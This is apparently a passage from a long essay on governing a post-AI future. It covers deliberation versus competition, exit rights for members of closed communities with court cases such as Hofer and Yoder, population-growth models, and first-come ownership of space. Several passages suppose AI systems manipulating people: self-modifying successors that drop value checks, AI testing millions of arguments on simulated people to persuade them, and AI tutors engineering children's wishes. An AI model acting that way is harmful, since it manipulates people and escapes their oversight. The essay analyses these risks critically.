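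The evidence is inconclusive. Dai's examples cover only a few years, and he acknowledged that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline. On the other hand, every past society that recovered from bad ideas faced some competition while doing so, so its recovery doesn't show what a community protected from competition would do. Dai thought that bad deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that it would destroy 10 per cent through errors that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent through errors that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second, so on his figures giving up competition would lose about 5 per cent of the future's potential value.

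Having many communities doesn't by itself reduce the expected loss. If one community controls everything and has a 50 per cent chance of going permanently wrong, the expected loss is half the resources. If ten equal communities each run the same risk independently, the expected loss is still half. As in the earlier example of ten isolated communities, at least one would almost certainly get it right, but the others might no longer be willing to listen to it.

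Christiano hoped to keep some of the discipline of competition without its harms. A careful group could look for choices that would make it lose in open competition, and then think hard about whether it endorses them anyway. States could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. The right to leave would then provide some of that discipline, as Tiebout's towns suggest, because Bob's community would lose members if its mistakes made life there miserable. It would not stop Alice, who harms nobody, from wasting what she has, and Charlie's disaster might happen before anyone thought of leaving.

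He also worried that AI would let people commit themselves forever to views they had not thought through, and he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. Such a rule would have to distinguish a promise to share the winnings of the competition, which his scheme may need, from an instruction to preserve a community's present values forever. Somebody would also have to inspect the communities' AI systems and overrule them, so decoupling may still require a guardian to prevent lock-in, even if it removes the need for one to prevent conquest.

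### Could values and competition stay linked?

Decoupling works only if people with very different values can compete equally well. People who prefer leisure might seem bound to acquire less than those who enjoy hard work. The usual answer is that, with enough foresight and self-control, they can work just as hard now and spend the proceeds on leisure later. Capable AI systems make this more plausible.

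However, a system that competes for centuries will have to modify itself and create successors. If Alice wants her resources to serve her values at the end, her system must check that each successor still shares them. Bob's system could skip the checks and expand faster. If checking slows Alice's growth by one percentage point a year, her share falls as it did when her wealth grew by 4 per cent and his by 5. The systems that did least to preserve their values would then come to control the future. Bob may not benefit either, since the successors that outgrow Alice's may no longer share his values.

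Competition might, however, favour a moderate degree of faithfulness over none, because a system that copies itself faithfully will have more descendants that resemble it. Checking may also take AI systems much less effort than it takes people. The most powerful human societies today are not the ones that try hardest to keep their values fixed, but this is weak evidence about machines. The objection is most serious for plans that last for centuries. If Alice needs only thirty years to deliberate, the same one-point handicap leaves her with 43 per cent, enough to make decoupling worthwhile as the temporary measure Christiano had in mind.

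### Reflection at machine speed and at human speed

Alice might need much less than thirty years if AI could also do the deliberating, as Stocker imagined. *For A Deep Reflection* takes a similar view. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) has the impression that some people in the field now take seriously a reflection lasting weeks or months. He thinks they are confusing two processes, which he calls learning and becoming.

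Learning means acquiring more accurate beliefs, and AI could speed it up enormously. Becoming means changing what one values and how one makes decisions. Suppose an AI system simulates Alice's future and tells her that after enough reflection she would want to fill the universe with a certain crystal. She still doesn't care about crystals, because she hasn't lived through the experiences that led the simulated Alice to value them. Different simulations may also lead to different values, and the system can't tell her which to trust without assuming some standard that she hasn't chosen. Even if she let an AI system decide for her, she would have to choose which one to obey. Torges concludes that AI can help with becoming as a teacher, friend or artist does, and that becoming takes about as long as a human life.

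His argument is more convincing for some moral questions than for others. If the farmers oppose cruelty and wrongly believe that fish feel no pain, learning that they do could quickly change how the farmers treat fish. If moral truths exist, AI could help people find them sooner, though Torges points out that people might still not want to act on them. His argument also concerns people who live at human speed. If a community's members were software running 1,000 times as fast as a brain, they could have the experiences as well as hear about them, and might change in a few weeks as much as other people do in decades.

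Now suppose the vegans are ordinary people but hand their moral inquiry to AI systems that think 1,000 times as fast as humans, while the farmers continue with their meetings and schools. In thirty years the farmers raise one generation, and the vegans' systems do 30,000 years' worth of thinking, three times the length of the reflection MacAskill imagined. The farmers would do well to consult the results on whether fish feel pain, but the vegans' own views on how much that pain matters may have changed no more than the farmers' have. The vegans must either follow their systems' conclusion without believing it or spend years coming to understand it.

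Torges expects people to defer increasingly to AI systems that keep proving right, partly because those who defer quickly will do better. The farmers would then lose influence by thinking for themselves. They could avoid some of this loss by leaving investment and defence to AI systems and deciding only moral questions themselves, as Christiano proposed. But their systems would often have to decide whether to give up profit for a moral principle before the farmers had decided which principles they held.

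The vegans might also become worse at judging what their systems tell them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. AI assistance improved their immediate results, but after about ten minutes of it, people who lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. These were short experiments on tasks with right answers, so they don't show that years of AI advice would weaken moral judgement. If it did, the vegans could find it hard to continue the inquiry without AI, and the farmers would have kept a skill that both communities might need.

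The difference in speed makes persuasion between them more dangerous. The vegans' systems could test millions of arguments on simulated farmers before sending the most effective one, and no farmer could check all the reasoning behind it. The farmers could use an equally fast AI system to filter what they receive, but then they would be relying on a machine to judge moral arguments, which they had wanted to avoid.

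Christiano wanted moral change to stay mostly slow and familiar, with people talking, adjusting their norms and raising new generations. When a reader asked whether there would be time for this, he said that he had imagined ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but that this might not be realistic. His best guess, held with little confidence, was that some people would deliberate for years or decades while agreements that others had reached at high speed protected them from a huge competitive loss. He also estimated that delaying expansion into space would lose only about a billionth of its value per year.

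Such an agreement might reserve a share of resources for the farmers until they are ready and forbid the vegans to send them persuasive messages in the meantime. AI systems would probably have to negotiate it on behalf of people who don't yet know what they want. It would also have to be enforced against communities that had become much more capable. If holding resources is far easier than seizing them, the farmers' own systems may be able to enforce it. Otherwise, the farmers would need outside help from something that works at machine speed.

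Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests starting with a much shorter commitment. The country that leads in AI could pause development for one month, and its leaders could then extend the pause if they decided they needed more time. A global convention could adopt a constitution that lasts one year. The reflection might take months, or thousands of years if people insist on doing it themselves instead of deferring to AI. Extensions are easier when one country can decide. If ten communities must all agree to each extension, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the first extension has only a 35 per cent chance of passing, and there is a 12 per cent chance that the first two both pass. The communities that think fastest will probably be the first to refuse, because they will have the least left to think about and the most to gain by moving on.

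## Philosophical arguments and court cases on leaving and on minorities within communities

An agreement that protects slow communities from fast ones does nothing for a person whose own community mistreats her. Most of the designs rely on the right of exit to protect her. The example of the livestock farmers' daughter who has come to believe that slaughter is murder can show how much protection that right gives. Suppose that she is called Hannah, is fifteen, and lives in a closed community. It owns all property in common, ends school at fourteen and keeps out news from elsewhere. Only baptised men vote, and girls usually marry at eighteen. Political theorists have argued since the early 1990s about what outsiders owe to someone in her position, and courts in Canada and the United States have decided cases that partly resemble hers.

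### Is freedom to leave enough?

Kukathas's moral argument against reforming communities like Hannah's begins with toleration. As Norton (2003) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of *The Liberal Archipelago*, many other liberals begin with autonomy, a person's ability to examine her life and choose how to live. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, for instance, wants to protect minority cultures because people need a culture to make choices, so he would not let a culture deny girls an education. Kukathas thinks toleration does not need to be justified by autonomy. People suffer when others force them to act against their conscience, and some would rather die. Forcing different groups into a common culture also leads to conflict, sometimes violent.

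Kukathas doubts that everyone needs to examine their life. He describes a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan who knows little of the world beyond his village and has little ability to evaluate his beliefs. The fisherman lives comfortably among family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his religion. It may be more in his interest to avoid challenges to his beliefs than to face them. Freedom of association is valuable to him even if he does not care about freedom, because it lets him live by beliefs he never chose.

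Hannah, unlike the fisherman, isn't content, but Kukathas can still reply that a person may be free to do something even when she would lose a great deal by doing it. What Hannah would lose by leaving therefore doesn't prove that anyone is holding her. He also points to the many failed state interventions in minority groups. For decades, governments in Australia and Canada took indigenous children from their families, often believing they were rescuing them. If a government may enter Hannah's home because her life there is bad, it could enter any home for the same reason.

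Norton agrees that illiberal groups may discriminate and restrict speech among their members, but he thinks leaving must be a real option. In a modern Western country, this means at least that everybody gets an education and can find some way to live outside the group. He would also intervene when parents refuse medical care for a child, saying that "the state ought to be able to exit the child". He treats the history of failed interventions as a reason for caution, but not as proof that intervention is never justified.

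Norton's position is more convincing, partly because Kukathas himself assumes a wider society that is open to people who leave their groups. If every other community were as closed as Hannah's, she would be free to leave but would have nowhere to go. Existing liberal states provide that open society, although nobody planned it for this purpose. In a world made up entirely of separate communities, somebody would have to make sure that an open society existed.

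### The people least able to go

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin challenged the reliance on a right to leave in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that the people a group treats worst are often the least able to leave it, because that treatment also takes away their means of leaving. In many cultural and religious groups, girls receive less schooling than their brothers, marry younger, and learn early that their duty is to serve their families, and a wife who leaves may lose her children.

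This matters even to women who stay, because the amount a member would lose by leaving limits how much the community can exploit them. If Hannah would lose 9 units a year by leaving and her brother would lose 3, the community can take three times as much from her as from him. It can also widen the difference by teaching him a trade and teaching her only housework.

Okin's other objection was that many women don't want to leave, even if they can. They value their language, their religion and their relatives, but want to change a few rules. Hannah objects to the slaughterhouse, but she loves her sisters and the songs they sing at harvest. If leaving is her only protection, she has to either accept the slaughterhouse or give up her life with her sisters.

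In *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994), the legal philosopher Leslie Green argued that members of a minority within a group keep their rights against the group whether or not they can leave it. Liberals protect minority groups because a majority could easily mistreat them, and the majority inside a group could mistreat an internal minority in the same way. Green thought that leaving a religion or culture is so hard and frightening that staying doesn't amount to giving up one's rights. Similarly, a citizen who is free to emigrate hasn't agreed to an unfair trial by staying. Green warned that without rights for internal minorities, a liberal society could become a "mosaic of tyrannies". Kukathas quotes this phrase and tries to answer the warning.

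Enforcing internal rights requires outsiders to judge a community's customs, and they may judge badly. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh replied to an earlier essay in which Okin seemed to want minority communities to reform themselves before they received group rights. He called this impractical, dangerous and counterproductive, partly because nobody can measure inequality between the sexes beyond a certain point. He gave the example of Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents that school would not corrupt them. Many French feminists saw the headscarf only as a symbol of subordination. If schools had banned it to free these girls, some of their parents might have kept them at home.

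Parekh's example is a good reason to ask girls what they want before helping them, but not to ignore a girl who has already said. Hannah has nobody to tell what she wants except the people who are keeping her where she is.

### What would make her exit effective

William Galston, a political theorist who favours giving groups wide freedom, set out four conditions for a meaningful right of exit in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002). A person must be aware of other ways of life (knowledge) and able to assess them if she wants to (capacity). She must be free from brainwashing (psychology) and able to take part effectively in at least one other way of life (fitness).

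Hannah meets some of the conditions better than others. She once read a pamphlet a trader left behind, so she knows of a community where nobody kills animals. She reads well enough to follow the pamphlet's arguments. But she has heard every week since infancy that people who leave are damned, and though she no longer quite believes it, she has nightmares about it. She can milk cows and sew, but those skills will not get her a job in the vegan community.

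A young person is able to leave in Galston's sense only if all four conditions hold. If each condition held for 80 per cent of the young people in a community, independently of the others, only 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent, would be able to leave. A course that taught all of them about other communities would raise the knowledge figure to 100 per cent, but the total to only 51 per cent. If the psychological condition failed for everyone, no one would be able to leave, even with better schools and more money.

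Galston's conditions describe what Hannah must be able to do, but they don't settle who should pay when leaving is expensive. Brian Barry addressed that in *Culture and Equality* (2001) by dividing the costs of leaving into three kinds:

- **Intrinsic costs** are part of leaving itself. A Catholic who leaves the church loses its sacraments, and no government could give them back to her.
- **Associative costs** arise when other people use their own freedom to avoid the leaver, as when old friends stop inviting her to dinner.
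- **External costs** are those that the group has no right to impose, such as dismissal from a job for changing one's religion.

A person who leaves a group has to bear the intrinsic costs, because nobody else can. She must usually bear the associative costs too, because sparing her would mean forcing people to be her friends. Outsiders may forbid the group from imposing external costs, or make it pay compensation for them.

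If Hannah were thirty, her parents would be entitled to refuse to see her again. But she is fifteen and still has a claim on them for food and shelter, so if they turn her out for doubting the faith, they are neglecting a child.

Some costs of leaving are hard to classify even when the person who leaves is an adult. Suppose a baker leaves the church but stays in the village, and all 200 of his neighbours start buying their bread elsewhere. The loss looks associative because each of them may shop wherever he likes. But it also looks external because together they have destroyed the baker's living, especially if the elders ordered the boycott.

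### Leaving without a share

One test of Barry's scheme is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist church whose members farm in colonies and own nothing individually. A colony in Manitoba expelled members who had joined another church, the Radio Church of God. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the expelled members asked the courts for a share of the property they had helped to build up.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsion and refused them a share. The majority saw the colony as an arm of the church rather than a business partnership, and the men had accepted its rules on property. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a rule under which converts forfeit everything makes this almost impossible. Esau explains in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* (2003) that a Hutterite who leaves without a gift from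 the colony takes nothing except the skills he has acquired.

The majority's argument is much stronger for adults who join with savings and know the terms than for people who grew up in a colony and agreed to its rules before they had seen any other life. But giving every leaver a full share could ruin those who stay. Suppose a colony has 100 adults and owns land and machinery worth $10 million. If twenty leave together with full shares, it must find $2 million, probably by selling land that the others need. Paying each of them $20,000 to start again would cost $400,000. Barry's distinction supports the smaller payment, because the colony must not leave them destitute but doesn't owe them a full share of its property.

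People who leave in large numbers may do better than people who leave alone. When the Manitoba Hutterites split in the 1990s, about a hundred colonies divided almost evenly between two factions, and several colonies split internally. After years of lawsuits, the factions' leaders agreed to divide the disputed colonies' assets in proportion to each side's numbers. Esau suggests that courts could make this the default when a religious group splits, unless its documents say otherwise. Such a rule would not help Hannah, a single girl, because it would apply only when a group splits.

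Canadian judges have done more to ensure that expulsions are fair. The dispute in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992) began when Daniel Hofer Sr. refused to stop making a hog feeder on which someone else held a patent. The colony ordered others to shun him at meals and worship. When he rejected the punishment, the colony told him he had expelled himself. It then asked the courts to remove him, three of his sons, and three young men who had supported him but were not yet baptised.

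The majority refused to uphold the expulsion because the colony had not given the men proper notice that it was considering expelling them, or a chance to answer. Justice McLachlin dissented, reasoning that Hofer knew the consequences and had freely chosen them. The colony then gave proper notice and expelled the men again, and a Manitoba court upheld the decision. They left without a share of the colony's property, although they had lived there all their lives.

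Even this protection depends on having something at stake that a court recognises. Canadian courts intervene when a property or contract right depends on membership, and a Hutterite's right to live in the colony and receive its support is important enough. But when a Toronto church expelled five members after they complained about an alleged heresy, the Supreme Court of Canada found that they had no legal recourse, according to infonews.ca's *Members of Ontario church cannot sue over expulsions from congregation*.

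The Hutterite cases also cast doubt on the usual choice between exit and intervention. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars see only these two options because they overlook how the state itself helps make members vulnerable. She thinks that considering the state's role will lead them to options that serve women and girls better. In *Hofer v. Hofer*, the state was involved from the start, since its law recognised the colony's title to the land and its officers could have removed anyone who refused to go. A court that refuses to enforce an unfair expulsion helps the weaker side without sending anyone into the community. Such a refusal can't help Hannah much, though, because her community wants to keep her.

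### Who decides what she learns?

Frieda Yoder, an Amish girl in Wisconsin, stopped going to school at fifteen. State law required attendance until sixteen, but the Amish believed high school would draw their children away from God and farm life. Wisconsin fined Frieda's father and the fathers of two other children $5 each. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the parents.

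Chief Justice Burger wrote that the First Amendment's protection of religious exercise outweighed the state's interest in one or two more years of school. The Amish already sent their children to school for eight years and then taught them farming and housework at home. They had supported themselves for centuries, and the state had not shown that those who left became a burden on others. Justice White agreed with the result, but only because so little schooling was at stake. He pointed out that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists, ballet dancers or historians, and that the state could try to keep those choices open.

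Justice Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's without considering the children's. Frieda had testified that she objected to high school because of her own religious beliefs, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. The other two children had not testified, and he wanted the lower courts to hear from them first. Burger answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, so the case did not raise the question of a child who disagreed with them.

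Hannah does raise it. Under Burger's reasoning, her parents would have a strong case if they had a record like that of the Amish. Under Douglas's, a judge would ask her, and she could say that she wanted to go to school. Church Law & Tax's *Freedom of Religion* quotes an American court as saying that judges have regularly upheld a mature minor's right to choose her own religion even when her parents object. But a hearing protects Hannah only if she can speak freely, and she may tell the judge what her parents want to hear if she has to go home with them that evening.

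The Supreme Court extended *Yoder* in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary schools. It at first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, then stopped allowing it. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued. The Court ordered, by six votes to three, that the board tell parents about the lessons in advance and let them withdraw their children while the lawsuit continued.

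Justice Alito rejected the view that *Yoder* was a special rule for the Amish. He held that the government burdens parents' religion when it requires instruction that poses, in *Yoder*'s words, "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. Such a requirement must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and restrict religion no more than necessary. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, answered that hearing about ideas one's parents reject is not coercion. She thought *Yoder* concerned a law that would have forced the Amish to abandon their way of life, whereas these parents objected to some books.

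An appeals court had taken a view closer to hers in 1987, in the case of fundamentalist parents in Tennessee who objected to ideas in their children's reading books. LaFollette (1989), in *Freedom of Religion and Children*, discusses this case and others in which parents tried to keep their children from hearing opposing views.

The decision would make it harder to give Hannah the class that UniGov requires for every child. A lesson on how to leave is very likely to undermine what her parents teach, so they could demand to keep her out of it. A lesson that had no such effect on any child would have little value. The class might survive strict scrutiny if it were short and factual, since protecting a child's ability to leave is a much stronger interest than convenience in running a school. *Mahmoud* doesn't settle whether it would, because the families in that case lived among people of many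 faiths and could scarcely hide other ways of life from their children, whereas one lesson a year might be all that Hannah ever heard of them.

### Staying to change the rules

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and did not want to leave it. She had married a Navajo man, and a 1939 tribal rule gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up in the pueblo and spoke its language, but they could not vote there and would have no right to stay in their home if she died. She and a daughter sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, in which Congress required tribes to give people equal protection of their laws.

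In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear Martinez's claim against the tribe. Justice Marshall wrote that Congress wanted both to protect individuals and to preserve tribal self-government, and had given federal courts power only to free people whom a tribe was unlawfully detaining. He wrote that other complaints belonged before the tribe's own institutions. Justice White, the only dissenter, thought a right against the tribe was of little use if Martinez could complain only to the body that had made the rule she was challenging.

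The ruling was about jurisdiction, so it doesn't show that the membership rule was fair. But it left her with roughly the arrangement that Kukathas favours, in which outsiders intervene only to free someone held against their will. A right to leave doesn't help a woman who wants the community to fully accept her children. Still, the United States had long taken land and authority from tribes, and its judges were poorly placed to tell the Santa Clarans who belonged to their community. Communities would have more reason to listen to an outside body that they had set up together.

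Leaving may even make reform from within less likely. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked why the Nigerian railways stayed so bad despite competition from trucks. He concluded that competition had drawn away the customers who would have complained the loudest. Because the government covered the railways' losses, managers had little reason to fear losing customers, and the customers who stayed were less likely to protest. Hirschman called leaving "exit" and protest "voice", and argued that people may never learn to use voice where exit is easy.

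Suppose Hannah's community has 100 voters, of whom 60 want school to end at fourteen and 40 reformers want it to continue. The reformers need to persuade 11 people for a majority of 51. If 15 reformers leave, 85 voters remain and a majority is 43. The remaining 25 reformers now need to persuade 18 people, and their best speakers have probably gone. Each person who leaves may be better off, but the girls left behind are worse off. If the same happens everywhere, people sort themselves into communities that agree, as Tiebout's model predicts, and each community loses the members most likely to notice its mistakes.

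However, the possibility of leaving can also make protest effective. If the colony needs its 40 reformers for the harvest and they can credibly threaten to go, the other 60 have a reason to compromise. Hirschman later described a case where exit and voice had helped each other, in a 1993 essay on the end of East Germany. The flight of thousands of people through Hungary in 1989 encouraged others to demonstrate at home, some of them chanting that they were staying. Okin had used his ideas in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) to explain power within marriage, where the partner who can leave more easily usually gets more of what he wants. This suggests that making it easier for Hannah to go would strengthen her position even if she stayed, provided that the elders care whether they lose her.

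### What each safeguard would do for her

Outsiders could help Hannah in several ways, which differ in how much power they require.

| Safeguard | What it gives Hannah | What it doesn't give her | Power over her community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside schooling | Knowledge of other lives and skills for living them | Money, a home or courage | High: teachers must enter, or she must go out |
| Exit fund | Rent, food and training while she finds work | A way to learn of the fund or reach it | Low if outsiders pay, higher if her community must |
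| Guaranteed place | A community that must admit her | A way to get there | None once she is out, but somebody must bind the hosts |
| Independent visits | A private chance to ask for help | Anything to ask for, if nothing else exists | Moderate: visitors must enter and see her alone |
| Internal rights | Protection from forced marriage, and perhaps a vote | A different way of life | High: judges must be able to overrule the elders |

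Schooling contributes the most to Galston's conditions of knowledge, capacity and fitness, but it takes years, so it should have started well before she was fifteen. It also requires the most regular contact with her community, which the elders will see as an attempt to convert their children. A possible compromise is to let the community run its own school and have outsiders test the pupils on reading, arithmetic and basic facts about other communities. The examiners would need power only over schools whose pupils failed.

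An exit fund works faster. Outsiders could finance it without taking anything from her community, and it need not be large. If one young person in ten leaves with $20,000, the fund costs $2,000 per child raised there. A community that had to pay would have another reason to discourage leaving, so a common levy on all communities would probably be better. Collecting the levy would require some authority, but not the power to enter people's homes.

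Money is of little use to people who leave if they have nowhere to go. One friendly community's promise to take her in might be enough for Hannah, but if the world depended on a single host, everyone who left would come under that host's influence. Dudek, a Polish scholar who has surveyed the literature on exit, asks whether leaving increases cultural diversity or serves as a means of assimilation. If only the vegans will take Hannah, she has to adopt their whole way of life, including the parts she dislikes. If there were several hosts, or a neutral town that belonged to no community, she could take time to decide. A right to return home within a year would make the decision even less frightening.

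Visits matter because a child usually has to ask for the other safeguards. If visitors see every child alone once a year, nobody can tell which of them complained, whereas the elders can identify a child who has to send for a visitor. Suppose that a girl who wants to leave has a 30 per cent chance of saying so at each visit. After three annual visits, the chance that she has told someone is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 per cent.

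Internal rights are the only safeguard in the table that helps people who want to stay. Some of them, such as a ban on forced marriage, also protect exit, because a wife with two children will find it much harder to leave than Hannah does now. Others, such as a vote for women, would change who governs the community, so Kukathas's worry about outside power applies much more strongly to them. It would be reasonable to first enforce the rights a girl needs to be able to leave, and to let members fight for the rest themselves once they can credibly threaten to leave.

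If a community adopted these safeguards voluntarily, no outside power would be necessary. But the communities that would refuse are the ones where girls like Hannah most need them. At a minimum, someone outside must be able to get a message to her and bring her out. That guarantees more than Kukathas wanted to, but it requires much less power than making every community liberal.

### When nobody wants to leave

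All of these measures assume that a mistreated person will at some point want to leave. Suppose the farmers acquire technology to control what their children want. An AI tutor might watch each child's reactions and adjust every lesson until she shows no curiosity about the outside world. The farmers might even create members who share their values from the start, as Ramsahoye imagines. Leah, who grew up in Hannah's community after this change, has finished a good school, has $20,000 waiting for her and can choose among ten hosts. When a visitor asks her each year whether she would like to leave, she honestly says no.

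Only the member herself can invoke the right of exit, so it fails if someone prevents her from invoking it or has removed her wish to. Guards and embassies can remedy the first problem, but not the second. Without the wish to leave, the right also stops limiting exploitation. If the thought of leaving horrifies Leah, she would find leaving worse than losing anything the community could take from her, so it can take almost everything.

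Outsiders have reason to investigate a community that nobody ever leaves, because some young people usually leave closed communities of ordinary people. If each of 100 young people had an independent 10 per cent chance of leaving, the probability that all of them stayed would be 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. But a community that can design minds can also design a few to leave, so that its departure rate looks normal. A community might also have no leavers because it is so pleasant that nobody has a reason to go.

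Ramsahoye's federation would protect entry as well as exit. Free entry helps because newcomers can see how people live and report it. But it doesn't reveal whether somebody has engineered the residents' contentment. If a newcomer is miserable there, that shows only that the life doesn't suit her, and Leah will tell her that it suits everyone else.

Galston's psychological condition comes closer, since it rules out brainwashing. But "brainwashing" suggests that captors changed the wishes a person already had, and Leah never had different wishes. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed a test based on how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she attended to the process that produced it and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from something that prevented her from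 reflecting on herself. If we tell Leah exactly how the tutor shaped her and she approves, she passes the main part of the test. But the tutor may also have produced her approval. She then passes only if the tutor did not damage her ability to reflect, and somebody who understood the tutor would have to find that out.

Another approach is to judge the upbringing rather than the wishes it produces. Joel Feinberg's *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) argues that adults must hold some of children's rights in trust until the children are old enough to use them. Parents violate such a right if they close off important choices before the child can make them. Feinberg discussed the Amish as an example, but his standard would apply much more strongly to Leah because an Amish child, unlike her, can still come to want another life. By this standard, the tutor acted wrongly even if no one can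 prove that Leah is unhappy.

Feinberg's standard is hard to apply because every upbringing closes off some futures. A child who spends ten years learning the violin will probably never be a gymnast, so somebody must decide how much an upbringing may close off. The standard is even harder to apply to minds that a community designs from the beginning. If the designers had chosen different basic desires, they might have created a different girl instead of Leah, in which case they took no future away from her. Forbidding the practice would then require a rule against creating people in this way, even if those people have no complaint. Nozick's ban on imagining people who are certain to want the life prepared for them is such a rule.

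A more practical test would be whether Leah's wish to stay depends on how the community treats her. An examiner could ask what she would do if the elders starved her, or if she learned that they had lied to her about the other communities. If she always answers that she would stay, we can learn nothing from her staying about whether her life is good. The community could train its children to pass, so the examiners would also have to inspect the tutors. Some people whom nobody has engineered would also fail. A nun who has vowed to remain in her convent through any hardship would give the same answers as Leah, and the examiners would need to know how each woman came to her answers.

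## Models of communities that grow at different speeds

A community that raises children like Leah, who never want to leave, gains their obedience and also keeps every child, while its neighbours lose some of theirs. If it has larger families as well, it could eventually make up almost the whole population without attacking or imprisoning anyone. Whether that would happen, and how much the slower-growing communities would lose, depends mainly on how many people leave and who owns what.

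### Shares of a growing population

Let the faster community grow by a fraction *f* each year and the slower one by *g*. If the faster community starts with a share *s* of all the people, its share after *t* years is

*s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *f*))^*t*]

Suppose the livestock farmers grow by 3.5 per cent a year and the vegans by 0.5 per cent, starting from equal numbers. After a century there are 31 times as many farmers as at the start and 1.6 times as many vegans, so the farmers make up about 95 per cent of the total. If the farmers had started with 1 per cent of the population, they would have 16 per cent after one century, 78 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three.

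No population can grow by 3.5 per cent a year forever, but scarcity doesn't necessarily help the vegans. Suppose food runs so short that both growth rates fall by 3 percentage points. The farmers then grow by 0.5 per cent a year while the vegans shrink by 2.5 per cent, so the vegans' share of the population falls about as fast as before. Scarcity protects the vegans only if each community has to live off its own land, because then the farmers' growth causes shortages only for the farmers.

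Departures can change the result completely. Suppose 3 per cent of the farmers join the vegans each year and adopt their smaller families. The farmers' numbers then grow by only 0.5 per cent a year, the same as the vegans' natural increase, and the vegans gain everyone who leaves. After a century the farmers are down to 20 per cent of the population. More generally, if a fraction *d* of the faster community leaves each year, its share tends towards 1 − *d*/(*f* − *g*), or towards zero if *d* is at least *f* − *g*. With these birth rates, the farmers would settle at two thirds of the population if 1 per cent left each year, and at one third if 2 per cent did.

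The right to leave therefore protects slow-growing communities as well as unhappy individuals, but only if enough people actually leave. A yearly loss of 3 per cent means that 60 per cent of any group of farmers will have gone within thirty years. Few closed communities are likely to lose members that fast, although only observation can settle the question.

Communities can also grow faster by making it difficult to leave. Suppose two communities start at the same size and both have enough children to grow by 3.5 per cent a year, but one loses 2 per cent of its members annually and the other loses none. After a century, the community that loses none is seven times as large as the other. If nobody enforces the right to leave, the communities that violate it will tend to become the largest, and any system that gives large communities more votes will give them more power over the rules.

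A smaller share of the population isn't a loss in itself. Even as one person in twenty, the vegans could go on living and reflecting as before, provided that the farmers couldn't use their greater numbers to claim the vegans' land or outvote them on the common rules. The rules of ownership therefore matter, most of all in space, where nearly everything is still unowned.

### First come or agreed shares

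Suppose that ships from Earth all travel at the same speed, and that whoever reaches a star first owns it. If the farmers launch in every direction and the vegans launch later, the vegans get nothing, whether the delay is a year or a day.

The delay matters so much because both communities start from the same place. If they lived around stars *D* light years apart, the later one would still reach some places first because it was closer to them. If both expanded at nearly the speed of light, a delay of *d* years would leave the later one with about (1 − *d*/*D*)/2 of the distant sky. With ten light years between them, a one-year delay reduces the vegans' share from 50 to 45 per cent, and a five-year delay reduces it to 25. Two communities on Earth are less than a twentieth of a light second apart, so practically any delay would leave the later one with nothing.

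Better ships could make up for a late start. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) worked out that over a distance *L*, a ship that leaves *d* years later at speed *v*₂ overtakes one travelling at *v*₁ if *L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂ is greater than *d*. To make up for a one-year delay to a target a billion light years away, a ship that already travels close to the speed of light has to become only about one part in a billion faster. For a star ten light years away, a ship that travels at half the speed of light has to become about 5 per cent faster. A community that spent a century reflecting while its engineers improved its ships could therefore reach distant stars first, even if others had already reached the nearby ones. Once nobody can build a better ship, the community that leaves first also arrives first.

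Sandberg also found that first-come ownership can let a slightly richer group take everything. If two groups leave together and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a slightly faster ship to every target, even if it has only 51 per cent of the solar system's resources and the other has 49 per cent. The weaker group's best hope is to launch early and in secret, which is the opposite of what anyone who favours reflection would want.

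If the communities divide the galaxies among themselves before anyone leaves, and everybody keeps the agreement, the vegans lose only what becomes unreachable or burns out while they deliberate. Christiano estimates this loss at a billionth of the value per year, so they would lose a ten-millionth of it in a century, 0.001 per cent in 10,000 years and 0.1 per cent in a million years. Even if his estimate is a thousand times too low, they would lose about 1 per cent in 10,000 years.

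The ownership rule therefore matters far more than the pace of reflection. Halving the time the vegans need to reflect would gain them almost nothing under agreed shares. Under first-come ownership they would still lose everything, even if a machine did their moral thinking in a week, because they would still be a week late.

Under first-come ownership, the vegans could also launch first and deliberate afterwards. A ship at 99 per cent of light speed takes about 1,010,000 years to reach a galaxy a million light years away. If the vegans deliberate for 1,000 years after the launch and then send their conclusions, the message arrives about 9,000 years before the ship. The vegans would need to trust the ship's AI to wait for orders and obey them. They would also have to reach their conclusions without the colonists. The expansion of the universe would eventually put the most distant ships beyond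 the reach of any message.

### How racing wastes resources

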